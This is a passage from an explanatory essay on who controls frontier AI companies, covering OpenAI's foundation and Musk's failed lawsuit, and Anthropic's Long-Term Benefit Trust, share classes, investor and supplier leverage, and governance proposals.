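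It is hard to tell how freely the Foundation can use these powers, because many of its directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor who thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote. Under OpenAI's safety framework, however, Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe to release. To block a release, the committee has to overrule that decision, probably while customers and investors are waiting.

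### The outcome of Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business and profiting from it. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach with a $10 billion investment in 2023 that made OpenAI drop its profit caps, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he wanted as much as $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

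In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland took two hours to reject every claim in Musk's suit against OpenAI because he had filed too late. It found that he had known about the alleged conduct before August 5, 2021, more than three years before he sued. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult.

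The jury therefore never decided whether investors' money had led OpenAI to betray its purpose. Musk owns a competing AI company, which gives him his own reasons to want OpenAI broken up, but a donor without that conflict of interest would have faced the same three-year limit for suing. OpenAI's structure changed in several steps between 2019 and 2025, and each step made it easier to argue that a donor should have sued over the previous one.

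### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and tried to build a safeguard before they needed it by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose main power is to elect directors. Unlike most trusts, it exists to serve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

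At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board later expanded to seven seats, and the trust elects four of them. Anthropic must also give the trust advance notice of certain major decisions. These include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026).

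An empty seat can cancel much of this power. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026 as the trust's fourth director. Another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. Reuters reported that under the plan for the listing, the open seat would be one of the three that shareholders elect, so the trust's four would be filled.

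A single board seat can give investors a partial veto that outsiders cannot assess. Before the listing, one of the shareholders' three directors represented investors who held preferred shares, a class with extra financial rights. loops found that certain new share issues would trigger compensation for existing investors unless this director approved. An earlier version of the charter also required either this director or 61% of the board to approve some matters, and the list of those matters was secret.

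### Anthropic's share classes after the listing

The registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 replaced this arrangement with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires one | Yes |
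| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Staff other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The founders needed the F share to keep control because they had divided their stock almost equally and each owned only a modest part of the company. Together they own roughly 10% of the company, and will own about 2% if they give away 80% of their shares as promised. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the F share lets them keep control even after giving away 98%. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the F share. In the filing, the company warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will usually make no difference to the result.

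Outside shareholders gain influence if the founders cannot agree. Without a majority among the founders, their 50.1% follows the Class A vote, so public shareholders would decide. Seven founders choosing between two options always produce a majority, but one resignation or abstention would leave six, who could tie. The F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups elected in different years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. This would slow a takeover, because a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at one meeting.

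The trust is less independent of the founders than its power to elect four of the seven directors suggests. One of its four seats belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *TechCrunch* article. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board.

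The trust chooses three directors on its own, the founders can normally choose three, and the employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's charter in effect gives employees the kind of power that brought Altman back to OpenAI. Employees know the company well and many joined because of its mission, which makes them a better check than outside investors. But they also own stock worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while the trustees own none.

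*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had not seen any rule that requires management to leave such a decision to the board.

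### Amazon, Google and Gulf money

Anthropic has given its largest partners very little formal power. Court filings reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of the company, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seat or right to send a board observer. Amazon, which had invested $8 billion by then, had no board seat either.

But both companies supply the chips and data centers that Anthropic depends on, and both sell Claude to their own cloud customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had made $895.4 billion in computing commitments by November 2026. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion. Revenue is growing quickly, so Anthropic won't need 13 years to pay, but it does need that growth to continue. A supplier could change Anthropic's plans more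 by delaying a data center six months than a shareholder could with 15% of the votes.

In a memo that *WIRED* published in July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states, although it would probably enrich "dictators". He wrote that the region easily had $100 billion or more available, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

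Amodei wanted purely financial investments that brought no control. But he recognized that the hope of money in later rounds would give Gulf investors some "soft power", which could make their next request harder to refuse. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without concessions and then hold firm. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion round that September. Nothing public suggests that it received special rights, and a minority stake among many other investors is about as close to Amodei's plan as one could expect. Still, the memo shows that Gulf investors had practical power before any of them had a vote. In 2024 Anthropic had reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy FTX's shares in the company, and a year later it had changed its position on the region because it needed capital.

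### The case that these structures protect the mission

Anthropic has raised about $93.5 billion without giving up control. Its offering sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and the buyers knew that their votes could not decide anything. Investors often accept this from companies they are eager to own. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

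Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also gives its directors some legal protection. They can put safety ahead of profit in a particular decision without losing a lawsuit merely for failing to maximize the share price. In its registration statement, the company warns investors that such decisions may hurt its finances in the short, medium or long term, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

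Anthropic has also made choices that cost it money. In a public exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei lists strict filters on biology questions, a delay in releasing the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, support for California's AI safety law, and a clash with the US Department of War. Amodei admits that one could find a selfish motive for each, but it is hard to find one that explains all of them better than concern about safety does.

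On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $800 million in sales at the third quarter's rate. Managers who answered to ordinary shareholders would at least have had to defend the delay.

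The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders can slow down without asking investors, but weak evidence about what would happen if investors objected. Anthropic's shares reached a record four days later, and $800 million is about 0.05% of the company's $1.5 trillion value. Smaller-scale research also continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The chief executive made the decision, so it did not test whether the trust could force a delay over a chief executive's objection.

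### The case that shareholders or commercial need can override them

The oldest objection to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is that shareholders may be able to dismantle it. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that "failsafe" provisions let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. The charter offers some reassurance, since loops found nothing in it that lets shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent. Any override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026.

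How much this matters depends on the threshold and on whose votes count. If the threshold were 75% of all votes, including the founders' 50.1%, the founders would need only about half of the public's votes to change the trust. If votes were counted by economic ownership alone, they would need the owners of more than 70% of the other shares. The trust is difficult to rely on as a safeguard while these terms are unpublished, and Anthropic could settle both points by publishing the agreement.

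A second objection concerns the trustees' expertise. They include a former head of the US central bank, a national security expert, a physicist and the head of a global health charity. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may be excellent at spotting conflicts of interest but still need Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

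The evidence for commercial need is stronger than the evidence for shareholder control, because it doesn't depend on secret terms. In the exchange with Amodei, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, pointed to $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revision of Anthropic's main safety policy. The revision dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop alone if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei calls the deals and the research spending ordinary business and defends the revision as necessary flexibility. No investor is known to have asked for the revision. Competition was enough to prompt it, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers, its best staff and its next round of funding to rivals that carry on.

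The registration statement also supports this. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails, and it will not slow down substantially unless the rest of the industry does too. The six-week delay a month later shows that "will not" was too strong, but a delay short enough for Anthropic to keep its place among its rivals is consistent with the rest of his reading.

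The founders are also investors. Each owns about 240 million shares, so one who gives away 80% would still have stock worth more than $5 billion at early December's prices. They may care far more about their mission than about money, but a structure that removes pressure from outside shareholders doesn't remove the founders' own wish to see the company win. The F share also makes them harder to replace if that wish affects their judgment.

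Anyone who thinks the company has neglected its purpose has few ways to hold it to that purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its competing interests, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 Anthropic shares, so a charitable foundation could afford enough shares to sue. It would probably lose, because courts rarely second-guess directors who have no personal conflict and can show that they considered those interests.

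### Limiting practical power

A company can structure conditional investment so that it gives up more ownership, instead of losing cash, if it fails the condition. If SoftBank's terms had lowered the valuation by 10% instead of halving the money, OpenAI would have given up about another 0.7% of the company for the $20 billion at stake if it missed the deadline. Its owners would have disliked that, but nobody would have had to cancel a data center. SoftBank might have refused, since the clause was meant to make failure painful, but a company with other offers should still ask for such terms.

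A company can refuse investors' demands more easily if it has cash and alternative suppliers. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before its listing. The listing and a private sale of non-voting shares raised about $119.5 billion more, but the total is less than 30% of its computing commitments. Contracts that let it postpone or resell computing would therefore do more for its independence than another funding round. Having several suppliers helps only if the company can move its work between their chips within weeks, which it has to test before a dispute.

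Employees should be able to sell shares on a fixed schedule, under a contract that does not let the buyer withdraw because the chief executive has changed. With such a contract, OpenAI's directors would still have faced a revolt in 2023, but fewer employees would have stood to lose money by staying neutral. A board that may have to remove a chief executive also needs a successor who has agreed to serve, a written explanation it can give the staff the same day, and a computing contract that continues no matter who is in charge.

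A body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust needs its own budget, lawyers and technical advisers, because otherwise it learns about risks only from the people it is supposed to check. It also needs a deadline for filling empty board seats. Sixty days would be reasonable, with a named reserve director who serves until the trustees choose someone. In 2026 the trust left a seat empty for more than four months, and throughout that time the chief executive held the deciding vote on a divided board.
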